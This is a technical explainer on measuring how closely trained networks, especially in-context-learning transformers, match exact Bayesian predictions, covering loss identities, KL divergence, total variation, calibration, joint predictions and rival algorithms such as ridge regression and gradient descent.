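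Testing both predictors on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts. The difference between their squared errors on one prompt is $0.0009-0.06(y-m)$, by the expansion above. Most of the outcome noise cancels because it affects both errors. The remaining variance is $0.06^2=0.0036$ per prompt, so about 440,000 prompts are enough. Halving the distance between the predictions quadruples the number of prompts required with this pairing, but multiplies it by sixteen without pairing.

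The squared distance from the posterior mean contains no outcome noise. In this example it is 0.0009 on every prompt, so a single prompt gives the exact answer. A real network's error varies between prompts. If the difference is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03, estimating the mean squared distance with a standard error of 10% takes 200 prompts. Rare, large errors require more prompts. A network that matches the posterior mean on 999 prompts in 1,000 but is off by 0.95 on the other also has a mean squared distance of about 0.0009. A test with 200 prompts would miss that error about 82% of the time, and a standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 prompts.

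Another advantage of the distance is that it can never be negative, whereas a paired estimate from 10,000 prompts in the first example has a standard error of 0.0006 and would be negative about 7% of the time. Its square root is also easy to interpret because it is in the units of the prediction. But the experimenter needs the reference prediction for every test prompt, and if that prediction is a sampled estimate, its error becomes part of the distance.

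### What overlapping loss curves can hide

Many papers plot the mean squared errors of a network and a Bayesian predictor against the number of examples in the context. If the curves overlap, the two predictors have similar total errors, but their predictions may still differ, because the squared difference between them can be a tiny part of the total. In the example above, a network that always predicts 0.03 too high has an error of 1.0009, while the Bayesian predictor has an error of 1.0000. On a plot 10 centimetres high with an axis from 0 to 2, their curves would be 0.045 millimetres apart, much less than the thickness of a line.

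Wakayama and Suzuki also ran a harder experiment with three kinds of regression, and reported these mean squared errors for a noise standard deviation of 0.1:

| Examples in context | Transformer | Exact Bayesian predictor | Difference | Transformer's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.027 | 1.12 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.814 | 1.738 | 0.076 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.047 | 43% |

The paper describes the transformer as tracking the Bayesian predictor. On a vertical axis from 0 to 20, the two error curves would appear to meet at five examples, even though the transformer's error there is 43% higher than the Bayesian predictor's. Averaging over context lengths would also hide this difference, because the difference at one example is more than twenty times as large as the difference at five. The table gives no standard errors, so the exact size of the difference at five examples is uncertain.

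Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noisy sums of sines and cosines and plotted both their squared error and their squared distance from the Bayesian prediction. The number of frequencies varied from 1 to 10 across functions, so the exact Bayesian prediction is an average of ten ridge regressions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Training prompts had up to 50 examples and test prompts up to 100. The squared error generally kept falling as the context grew, but the squared distance from the Bayesian prediction levelled off after a few examples.

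These two results are compatible because the posterior variance keeps falling. Suppose it equals $1/n$ after $n$ examples, while the gap stays at 0.01. Their sum, which is the error apart from noise, falls from 0.11 at 10 examples to 0.02 at 100, so the loss curve still drops even though the gap does not shrink. The gap is a tenth of the posterior variance at 10 examples and equals it at 100.

The squared distance equals the square of the mean difference plus the variance of the difference, so it does not show whether the network errs in a consistent direction. A network that is always 0.03 too high has the same squared distance as one that is equally often 0.03 too high and 0.03 too low. Reporting the mean of $f-m$ as well distinguishes the two cases.

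### When the gap is negative

The identity fails when the test tasks do not come from the prior behind the reference. Suppose every test coin is fair and the context has ten tosses. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. The Bayesian forecast under the uniform prior is $(k+1)/12$, where $k$ is the number of heads. Since $k$ has a variance of 2.5, the Bayesian forecast's expected squared error is higher by $2.5/144=0.0174$, and the constant forecast has a gap of $-0.0174$.

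The constant forecast beats the Bayesian prediction only on coins that are close to fair. With ten tosses, it has the lower expected error for any bias between 0.371 and 0.629, which covers about 26% of the coins under the uniform prior. Its error is higher on the other coins, by enough that its average gap over the whole prior is $+0.0694$.

To see where the proof breaks down, let $t$ be the true mean of the outcome given the prompt, under the distribution that produced the test data. Then

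$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-m)(m-t)].$$

On data from the prior, $t=m$ and the last term vanishes. With fair coins and a constant forecast, $f=t=0.5$, so the last term is $-2\times0.0174$ and the total is $-0.0174$. The squared distance is still $+0.0174$, which correctly measures how far the network's predictions are from the Bayesian ones but no longer equals the difference in loss.

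A shift in the inputs is less serious. In regression, the inputs alone usually carry no information about the function, so drawing them from a different distribution changes neither the formula for the posterior mean nor the identity. The gap may grow, because the network has to predict at unfamiliar inputs. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for smooth predictors, the gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This is the least average distance the prompts must move to turn one distribution into the other.

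The formula can also reveal a wrong reference. Suppose the true prior is uniform, but the reference uses a Beta(½, ½) prior and so forecasts 0.75 after one head. A network that has learned the correct forecast, 0.667, has a squared distance of 0.0069 from this reference, but its expected squared error is 0.0069 lower than the reference's. Reporting both the squared distance and the paired loss difference is useful because a disagreement larger than sampling error means the reference does not match the test data.

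### Putting the gap on a scale

A gap of 0.0009 could be negligible or serious, depending on the size of the outcomes and how much the context reveals about them.

Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of input dimensions, which is 20 in their task. The weights and inputs are standard Gaussian, so the outcome has variance 20, and a predictor that always outputs zero has a normalised error of 1. The transformer's normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples corresponds to a squared error of 0.4, or a typical error of 0.63 on outcomes with a standard deviation of 4.5. Dividing by dimension makes problems of different sizes comparable, but does not adjust for noise or context length.

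Dividing the gap by the posterior variance compares the network's avoidable error with the unavoidable error in predicting the noise-free value. This ratio is undefined in Garg and colleagues' task from 20 examples onwards, because the posterior variance is zero. Dividing the gap by the Bayesian predictor's improvement over a trivial predictor, such as a constant forecast, gives the share of the possible improvement that the network has missed.

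These choices can give opposite impressions. The table below is for a coin with a uniform prior and a network whose forecast always differs from the Bayesian one by 0.03. The average posterior variance after $n$ flips is $1/(6(n+2))$, and the trivial predictor always forecasts 0.5.

| Tosses seen | Gap | Gap ÷ posterior variance | Gap ÷ improvement over 0.5 | Tosses the Bayesian predictor needs for the same error |
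|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 6.5% | 1.3% | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 55% | 1.1% | 64 |

With more tosses, the network seems to get better relative to the trivial predictor but gets much worse relative to the posterior variance. Both comparisons are correct. After 100 tosses, a forecast that differs from the Bayesian prediction by 0.03 still captures most of the information in the tosses, but a Bayesian predictor would have been equally accurate after 64. The posterior variance is the better scale for testing whether the network uses all the evidence, and the improvement over a trivial predictor is better for judging whether the network is useful.

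Joo and Klabjan use the comparison in the last column. They set a target error and divide the number of examples the transformer needs to reach it by the number the Bayesian predictor needs. The targets are quantiles of the errors the transformer reached, and a higher quantile means a more demanding target. Averaged over nine combinations of signal and noise strength, the ratio was at most 1.1 up to the 0.3 quantile, which took 19 examples on average to reach. It was about 1.2 at the 0.7 quantile and about 1.45 at the 0.99 quantile.

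The highest ratios, including 1.45, mostly concern contexts longer than those in training, where training does not constrain the predictions. On average, the 0.6 quantile already corresponds to 50 examples, the longest context in training. Up to that length, the transformers needed at most about 20% more examples than the Bayesian predictor. Joo and Klabjan argue that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. They prove that the number of extra examples must grow under certain conditions, but their theorem assumes that the gap never falls below some positive level in long contexts. Larger models and longer training prompts lowered the gap in their experiments but did not remove the inefficiency.

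A ratio of examples is easy to understand but sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. If the loss after $n$ examples is $1+1/n$, it equals 1.02 at 50 examples. Measuring it as 1.025, an error of half a percent, would lower the matching number of examples to 40. The ratio is also undefined if the network never reaches the target. When Joo and Klabjan also took targets from a standard model-selection method, the transformers failed to reach the hardest targets in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best method.

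### Regret and distance in one experiment

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) plots the exact Bayesian estimator's excess error next to the distance between that estimator and a transformer. The task is empirical Bayes, which means estimating many related quantities that come from the same unknown distribution. For example, an insurer might want to estimate each customer's accident rate from one year's accidents, using the other customers' accidents as evidence about the distribution of rates. That distribution is the latent task, and the transformer estimates all the rates at once from all the accident counts.

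Statisticians compare such estimates with those of an oracle that is given the distribution of rates. Regret is the extra squared error over the oracle's, and it equals the mean squared distance from the oracle's estimates. As with the hidden table, the right reference is the exact Bayesian estimator, which must infer the distribution from the counts, rather than the oracle. Averaged over the training prior, the transformer's regret is the exact estimator's regret plus the mean squared distance between their estimates. If the exact estimator's regret is 0.50 and that distance is 0.01, the transformer's regret is 0.51.

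To make the exact estimator easy to compute, Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on lists of 2, 5 or 10 distributions. For every size, the squared distance between the transformer and the exact estimator was small compared with the exact estimator's regret. They had selected the lists for high regret from 2,000 candidates of each size. This makes the test more discriminating, because when regret is low, the exact estimator and the oracle give nearly the same estimates, and a transformer close to one is close to both. It also makes the distance look smaller by comparison, so the ratio may not be typical of other lists.

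Cannella and colleagues then used the distance to study sequences longer than those in training. If a transformer was trained on $n$ counts and tested on $n_{\text{test}}$, its estimates were closest to those from a modified posterior that raises the likelihood to the power $n/n_{\text{test}}$, which gives the longer sequence only as much weight as $n$ counts. The transformers had no information about position, and in the idealised model that they analyse, the output for each count depends only on that count and on the proportions of the different counts in the sequence, so repeating the whole sequence would leave the estimates unchanged. A coin predictor with the same property, trained on four tosses, would forecast 0.667 after 6 heads in 8 tosses, just as it would after 3 heads in 4, whereas the Bayesian forecast after 6 heads in 8 is 0.7.

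## How are whole predictive distributions compared?

For a network that outputs probabilities, log loss replaces squared error, and KL divergence replaces the squared distance between predictions. If the test data come from the training prior, the network's average log loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by the average KL divergence from the Bayesian distribution to the network's.

### The log-loss identity

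For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the posterior predictive probability of outcome $y$ and $q(y)$ the network's probability. If $y$ occurs, the network's log loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$. Outcomes follow this prompt with probabilities $p(y)$, so the average excess is

$$\sum_y p(y)\big[-\log q(y)\big]-\sum_y p(y)\big[-\log p(y)\big]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=D(p\,\|\,q).$$

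The last expression is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the Bayesian forecast for heads under a uniform prior is 2/3. If a network outputs 0.70, its loss is 0.049 nats lower than the Bayesian predictor's when the next toss lands heads and 0.105 nats higher when it lands tails. The network therefore does better on two tosses out of three, but its average loss is still 0.0026 nats higher. This average difference can be calculated directly from the two forecasts, whereas estimating it from actual tosses with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 79,000 tosses after this context.

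Many papers report the *predictive likelihood*, which is the probability a predictor gave to the outcomes that then occurred. Its average logarithm is the negative of the log loss, so the difference in this average between the two predictors also estimates the KL divergence. A single predictor's likelihood is hard to interpret because it depends on how predictable the outcomes are. The best possible average is $-0.69$ nats per toss for a fair coin and $-0.50$ for a coin with a known bias of 0.8. For continuous outcomes, the likelihood also depends on the units. Converting metres to centimetres lowers every log density by 4.6 nats but leaves the difference between two predictors unchanged.

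### Direction and zero probabilities

The KL divergence usually changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. The log-loss identity requires the order $D(p\,\|\,q)$, with the Bayesian probabilities as weights, because the outcomes occur with those frequencies.

In this order, the divergence is infinite if the network gives zero probability to an outcome with positive Bayesian probability. Suppose the Bayesian probability of that outcome is 0.001. A test that scores 100 observed outcomes will not include it about 90% of the time, and the measured loss then looks normal. A direct comparison of the two distributions reveals the zero even if the outcome never occurs. Some programs replace zeros with a small floor to keep the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the floor. In this example, the outcome adds 0.007 nats to the divergence with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and 0.021 nats with a floor of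 $10^{-12}$.

The reverse order, $D(q\,\|\,p)$, is infinite when the network gives any probability to an outcome that the context has ruled out. Suppose ten outcomes remain, all equally likely, and the network gives each of them 0.099 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the excluded ones. Then $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the extra log loss from this error, is only 0.010 nats, but $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite.

### Four measures on one example

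Three other measures compare the two distributions at each prompt. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest amount by which they differ on the probability of any event. Top-choice agreement is the share of prompts on which both rank the same outcome first. The *entropy error*, the main measure that Agarwal and colleagues use, is the difference between the entropies of the two distributions, usually taken as an absolute value.

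Suppose the Bayesian prediction for three outcomes is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The table compares it with three possible network outputs.

| Network's prediction | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Entropy error (nats) | Same top choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.102 | 0.2 | 0 | no |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.233 | 0.3 | 0.391 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | infinite | 0.2 | 0.357 | yes |

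The prediction (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) has no entropy error because it contains the same three probabilities as the exact distribution, in a different order. Its top choice is wrong, but its KL divergence is less than half that of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which has the right top choice but is far too confident. The prediction (0.6, 0.4, 0) ties for the lowest total variation in the table but has the highest KL divergence.

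Top-choice agreement is especially unstable when the leading outcomes are nearly tied. If the Bayesian prediction is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and the network outputs (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the top choices differ although the total variation distance is only 0.01. Total variation gives little weight to rare outcomes. If an event has probability one in a thousand and the network gives it one in a million, the total variation distance is only 0.001. The KL divergence is 0.006 nats, more than twice that of the coin forecast of 0.70 above, even though that forecast had a larger total variation distance of 0.033.

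*Calibration* is measured over a set of prompts. A predictor is calibrated if outcomes to which it gives probability 0.3 occur 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Experimenters can check this without a Bayesian reference, so it is popular for real data. On data from the training prior, the exact Bayesian predictor is calibrated, but so are many worse predictors. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on half the prompts and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) on the other half. A network that always outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is perfectly calibrated, since those are the overall frequencies, but it has a KL divergence of 0.025 nats on every prompt because it ignores the context. A network that swaps the two predictions has no entropy error but is badly calibrated, because outcomes to which it gives probability 0.5 occur 30% of the time.

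### Pinsker's inequality as a check

Although these measures can rank predictions differently, they are not independent. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance for a given KL divergence in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the prediction (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.226, and the actual distance is 0.2. Total variation distance does not limit KL divergence, since the prediction (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a modest total variation distance and an infinite KL divergence. The inequality still holds if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. It also holds for averages over prompts, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

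Readers can therefore use Pinsker's inequality to check published results without rerunning the experiments. For one task, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. With that KL divergence, the total variation distance can be at most 0.0074. Even if they left out the factor of one half in the definition of total variation, the corrected distance would be 0.009, still too large. The two figures must come from different sets of predictions or use a different definition, or one of them contains a numerical error. A total variation distance of 0.018 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, which would still be a close match to the Bayesian prediction but is about six times the reported value.

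### A sampled reference

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) also used top-choice agreement and total variation to compare approximations of Bayesian neural networks with a reference, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. Their posterior is over a network's weights rather than latent tasks, and it has no exact formula. To build the reference, they sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new weights by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior's surface. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they averaged the predictions of 720 sampled networks from three independent runs. This took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

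| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with reference | Total variation from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one run against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| The same with preconditioning | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

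The stochastic-gradient samplers are approximations that use less computation by estimating each step from part of the data. The ensemble had higher top-choice agreement than the preconditioned sampler but also a slightly larger total variation distance, so which of them counts as more Bayesian depends on the measure.

Separate runs of the reference method agreed with each other on only 94% of the images, so 92.7% is close to the highest agreement that could be measured against this reference. A closed-form posterior has no such limit, because a perfect predictor would agree with it on every prompt, apart from exact ties.

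The methods closest to the reference were not always the best by other standards. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensemble was among the best calibrated, while two stochastic-gradient samplers matched the reference's calibration curve more closely than the ensemble did. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the ensemble was right 77.0% of the time and the reference 70.9%. Neither result conflicts with the log-loss identity, because photographs do not come from a prior over network weights, and so the Bayesian prediction is not guaranteed to be calibrated or optimal for them.

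### Continuous outcomes and bins

Networks that predict a continuous outcome often divide its range into bins and output one probability per bin. The predicted density is constant within each bin and equals the bin's probability divided by its width. Müller and colleagues choose the bin edges so that all bins are equally likely under the training prior. An outcome outside the bins would have zero density and an infinite log loss, so for unbounded outcomes they replace the constant density in the outermost bins with the tails of a normal distribution.

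The best bar chart gives every bin its exact Bayesian probability, as Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove for log loss. It still differs from the smooth Bayesian density, which varies within each bin. Kang and colleagues bound the difference. If the density's slope never exceeds $L$, the widest bin has width $h$, the bins cover the range from $a$ to $b$, and the outcome falls outside that range with probability $\varepsilon$, then

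$$\mathrm{TV}\le\tfrac12\,L\,h\,(b-a)+\varepsilon.$$

The worked regression had a Gaussian forecast with mean 1.6 and variance 1.05. With 20 bins of width 0.5 between $-4$ and 6, the best bar chart has a total variation distance of about 0.049 from this Gaussian and a KL divergence of about 0.010 nats. With 100 bins of width 0.1, the distance falls to 0.010 and the divergence to 0.0004. The total variation distance shrinks in proportion to the bin width, and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. The bound gives 0.58 and 0.12 for the two widths, so it shrinks at about the same rate as the total variation distance but is about twelve times too large.

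If an experimenter compares the network's bar chart with the smooth density instead of comparing bin by bin, a perfect 20-bin network in this example would seem to have an error of 0.049. Comparing densities is still appropriate for judging how good the forecast is for a user who needs a density.

Bins that are fine enough for short contexts can be too coarse for long ones. In a regression without noise, the posterior predictive distribution keeps narrowing as examples accumulate. If its standard deviation is 0.05 and it is centered in a bin of width 0.5, the best bar chart has a total variation distance of 0.57 from it. Noise in the outcomes prevents this because the predictive variance cannot fall below the noise variance.

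Kang and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 32 attention layers and 16 to 256 bins on two kinds of regression whose exact predictive distributions are Gaussian. They measured the total variation distance between the exact density and the transformer's bar chart, so their results include the error from the bins. The average distance fell steadily with more bins and with more layers. Their theory explains both trends. They construct weights that let the attention layers compute the predictive mean and variance by successive approximation, and a small final network converts these into bin probabilities. The approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and the error from the bins shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. The theorem does not show that training finds such weights, and the transformers in the experiments had restricted weight matrices modelled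 on the construction.

For continuous outcomes, experimenters usually check calibration by testing whether the network's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Intervals that ignore the context can also pass this test by being wider than necessary. Kang and colleagues therefore plot the average width of the network's intervals beside that of the exact ones.

### Predictions of several outcomes at once

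A predictor can match the Bayesian distribution for each outcome separately and still get the joint distribution wrong. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For a single toss, both have a 0.5 chance of heads. For two tosses, each of the four possible results has probability 0.25 with the fair coin, while with the other coin two heads and two tails each have probability 0.5 and mixed results are impossible. A predictor that treats the second coin as fair has a KL divergence of zero for the first toss and 0.693 nats for the pair.

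A network that reads a sequence and predicts every next symbol does specify probabilities for whole sequences, because one can multiply its successive predictions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence for the whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step:

$$D\big(p(x_{1:n})\,\|\,q(x_{1:n})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t-1})\big)\Big].$$

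The expectation is over contexts from the training prior. In the example of the two-headed or two-tailed coin, the whole 0.693 nats appears at the second toss, where the correct forecast is 0 or 1 but the predictor still outputs 0.5. Testing at every step therefore also checks the joint prediction, but testing at a single context length does not.

Regression networks often predict at several query inputs from the same context, and each prediction ignores the outcomes at the other queries. In the worked regression, two new outcomes at $x=2$ each have a predictive variance of 1.05. Uncertainty about the shared weight $w$ contributes 0.8 of that variance, so the two outcomes have a correlation of $0.8/1.05=0.76$. Even if a network outputs the exact Gaussian for each query, multiplying the two densities gives the wrong joint distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.43 nats. Obtaining the correlation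 from such a network requires adding a possible first outcome to the context and predicting the second outcome again.

Osband and colleagues measured this problem in learning methods that train from scratch on each dataset. A random neural network with two inputs assigned points to one of two classes. Each method learned from 1 to 1,000 labelled points, then predicted either one new label or ten at once.

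| Method | KL, one label (nats) | KL, ten labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A prior function is a fixed random function added to each member of the ensemble to keep the members' predictions diverse where data are scarce. Adding prior functions made no measurable difference for single labels but lowered the divergence for ten labels by a quarter. The single network treats the labels as independent, and its divergence for ten labels is roughly ten times that for one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that, over ten random seeds, most methods were statistically indistinguishable from a single network on one label but clearly different on ten.

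These divergences are measured from the labelling network's probabilities, which no method could determine from the data. An exact Bayesian predictor would therefore also have a positive score. That score is unknown because the exact posterior takes too much computation, but it would be the same constant in every comparison. Subtracting two methods' scores removes the constant, so the ensemble with prior functions is closer to the exact joint prediction than the plain ensemble by about 0.34 nats, apart from sampling error.

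The difference matters for decisions. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the two-headed or two-tailed coin once, then keep using it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Forecasts for single tosses don't favor this plan because they are the same for both coins. Osband and colleagues also had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 options with uncertain rewards. Over 50,000 choices, the reward a method missed correlated strongly with its divergence for ten labels, but not significantly with its divergence for one.

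## Could a different algorithm make nearly the same predictions?

A network that follows a different rule can still come close to the Bayesian predictions if that rule does too. An experimenter can calculate how far a rival rule's predictions are from the Bayesian ones before training any network. The test can distinguish the two rules only if the network's predictions are clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than the rival rule's are.

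### A rival for the coin

Under the uniform prior, the Bayesian forecast $(k+1)/(n+2)$ adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed tosses. A close rival adds half of each and forecasts $(k+\frac12)/(n+1)$, which would be correct under a Beta(½, ½) prior. The two forecasts differ by

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}-\frac{k+\frac12}{n+1}=\frac{\frac n2-k}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so $k$ has mean $n/2$ and variance $n(n+2)/12$. The mean squared difference is therefore

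$$\frac{n(n+2)/12}{(n+1)^2(n+2)^2}=\frac{n}{12(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

Dividing the rival's distance by the average posterior variance, $1/(6(n+2))$, gives $n/(2(n+1)^2)$. This ratio is 12.5% after one toss, 4.1% after 10 and 0.49% after 100, which makes these rules hard to tell apart in long contexts.

Root mean squared distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a network must be closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the rival if its distance from the Bayesian forecast is less than half the rival's. This guarantee requires the network's mean squared distance to be below a quarter of the rival's, a threshold of 0.0017 after one toss but only 0.000002 after 100. A network whose forecasts are typically off by 0.002 after 100 tosses would look excellent on a plot, but its mean squared distance is about 0.000004, so it could be closer to the rival.

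Some long contexts distinguish the Bayesian predictor from its rival better than average. After 100 tosses without a head, the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.0098 and the rival's is 0.0050. The KL divergence between these forecasts is 0.0019 nats, about 120 times as large as after 25 heads in 100 tosses. This context isn't rare, since one sequence in 101 begins with 100 tails under the uniform prior.

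### Rivals in regression

For regression, the obvious alternatives are least squares, which ignores the prior, and ridge regression with the wrong penalty. In the worked regression, with noise variance 0.25 and the single pair $(1,1)$, the Bayesian weight is 0.8, while least squares gives 1 and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 0.5.

To see how these rivals behave in longer contexts, suppose every input is 1, so that each outcome is a noisy reading of the weight. After $n$ outcomes, the Bayesian estimate is their sum divided by $n+0.25$, while ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ divides the sum by $n+\lambda$. The sum has variance $n(n+0.25)$ and the posterior variance is $0.25/(n+0.25)$, so the mean squared distance between the two estimates, as a share of the posterior variance, is $4(\lambda-0.25)^2\,n/(n+\lambda)^2$.

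| Rival | 1 observation | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, half a head and half a tail | 12.5% | 4.1% | 0.49% |
| Coin, raw share of heads | 200% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Regression, least squares | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Regression, ridge with penalty 1 | 56% | 19% | 2.2% |

In long contexts, the predictions of all four rivals approach the Bayesian ones, but those from a few steps of gradient descent may not. Gradient descent starts with a weight of zero and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples. After one step, the weight is the step size times $\sum x_iy_i$. If every input is 1, some step size reproduces the Bayesian estimate exactly. With varied inputs, no fixed step size does, because the Bayesian estimate divides $\sum x_iy_i$ by a quantity that depends on $\sum x_i^2$.

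For standard Gaussian inputs and the best step size at each context length, the squared distance is 0.58 times the posterior variance after one example, 5.1 times after 10 and 7.6 times after 100, and it approaches 8 times as the context grows. The ratio rises because a single gradient step uses the data inefficiently, which is more noticeable with more examples. With many steps, gradient descent converges to least squares, so long contexts again stop being useful for telling the algorithms apart.

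### Early comparisons with textbook algorithms

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on noise-free linear functions of 8 inputs and compared it with several rival algorithms. They used two measures. The first is the mean squared difference between two algorithms' predictions. The second is the squared distance between the weight vectors implied by those predictions. To find an algorithm's implied weights, the experimenter keeps one context fixed, records the algorithm's predictions at many query inputs, and fits a weight vector to them. This works even if the algorithm doesn't output its weights.

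On both measures, the transformer was much closer to least squares than to nearest neighbours, ridge regression or one step of gradient descent. The informative contexts have fewer than 8 examples, because many weight vectors then fit perfectly. With two inputs and the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ both fit, but at the query $(1,0)$ they predict 1 and 2. A second example in a different direction would determine the weights, so all exact fits would agree.

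This experiment could not distinguish least squares from Bayesian prediction. With no noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is the shortest weight vector that fits every example, which is also the vector that least squares conventionally returns. With noise, the two differ, because the Bayesian prediction matches ridge regression instead. Akyürek and colleagues report that which algorithm best matched the transformer depended on the noise level and the transformer's depth, and that large transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors.

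Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, asked which iterative method a transformer's layers resemble. They retrained the output stage for every layer, so that each layer produced its own prediction, and compared these predictions with successive steps of gradient descent and of an iterative form of Newton's method. The Newton method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ by replacing it with $2M-MSM$. In one dimension, each step squares the relative error $1-MS$, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, 0.0625 and then 0.0039. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.5, it needs eight steps from a weight of zero to reach 0.0039.

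Each middle layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match successive layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. Comparing only final predictions would not have distinguished the two methods, since both converge to least squares.

Fu and colleagues also used inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose $S$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 1/100 removes only 1% of the error in the weaker direction per step, so it needs 459 steps to reduce that error to 1%. Newton's method needs 9 steps if it starts from the result of one gradient step. Such inputs barely slowed the transformer's improvement from layer to layer. This is evidence against ordinary gradient descent, but not for Newton's method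 specifically, since Fu and colleagues note a later finding that a modified gradient descent can converge at a similar rate by approximating the inverse implicitly.

Their measures use cosine similarity, which can miss differences between predictors because it compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The weight vectors $(0.8,0.4)$ and $(1,0.5)$ have a similarity of 1, although the second gives predictions 25% larger. If the inputs are orthogonal and equally long, ridge regression gives parallel weight vectors for every penalty, so comparing their directions cannot detect a wrong penalty. When outcomes are noisy, the similarity between two predictors' errors is also inflated, because both error vectors contain the same noise. For outcomes of variance 1, the earlier network that was always 0.03 too high would have a similarity of 0.9996 to the Bayesian predictor. Most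 of Fu and colleagues' results are for noise-free data, where ignoring length is the only one of these problems that arises.

### Fitted settings favour the rival

Researchers often tune the step size and number of steps in gradient descent, or the penalty in ridge regression, to match the network as closely as possible. The reference predictor has no settings to tune, because the training prior and the noise level determine it completely.

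For the coin, the Bayesian rule is the case $a=1$ of the family $(k+a)/(n+2a)$, where $k$ is the number of heads in $n$ tosses. The best-fitting rule in this family therefore always fits the network at least as well as the Bayesian rule does. Suppose a network forecasts 0.69 after one head and 0.31 after one tail. Setting $a=0.816$ fits both forecasts, while the Bayesian rule misses each by 0.023. If the network follows the fitted rule, it should forecast 0.930 after ten heads in ten tosses, whereas the Bayesian forecast is 0.917. If the network forecasts 0.917, the fitted rule only described its error at one toss. An experimenter should therefore fit the alternative rule's parameters on some contexts and compare its predictions with the network's on others.

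By this standard, the straight-line relation between layers and Newton steps in Fu and colleagues' results is stronger evidence than the closeness of any single match. They could choose the number of steps separately for each layer, but that didn't force the numbers to rise in equal increments.

Researchers can also rule out a family of algorithms by training on data for which no single setting works. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues trained one transformer on regressions with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, without labelling which was which. It came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, which no ridge regression with a fixed penalty could do. This rules out a fixed penalty, but not an algorithm that picks one of two penalties and ignores the other. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can come close to the Bayesian error this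 way, by holding out part of the context and keeping the penalty that gives the best predictions on that part.

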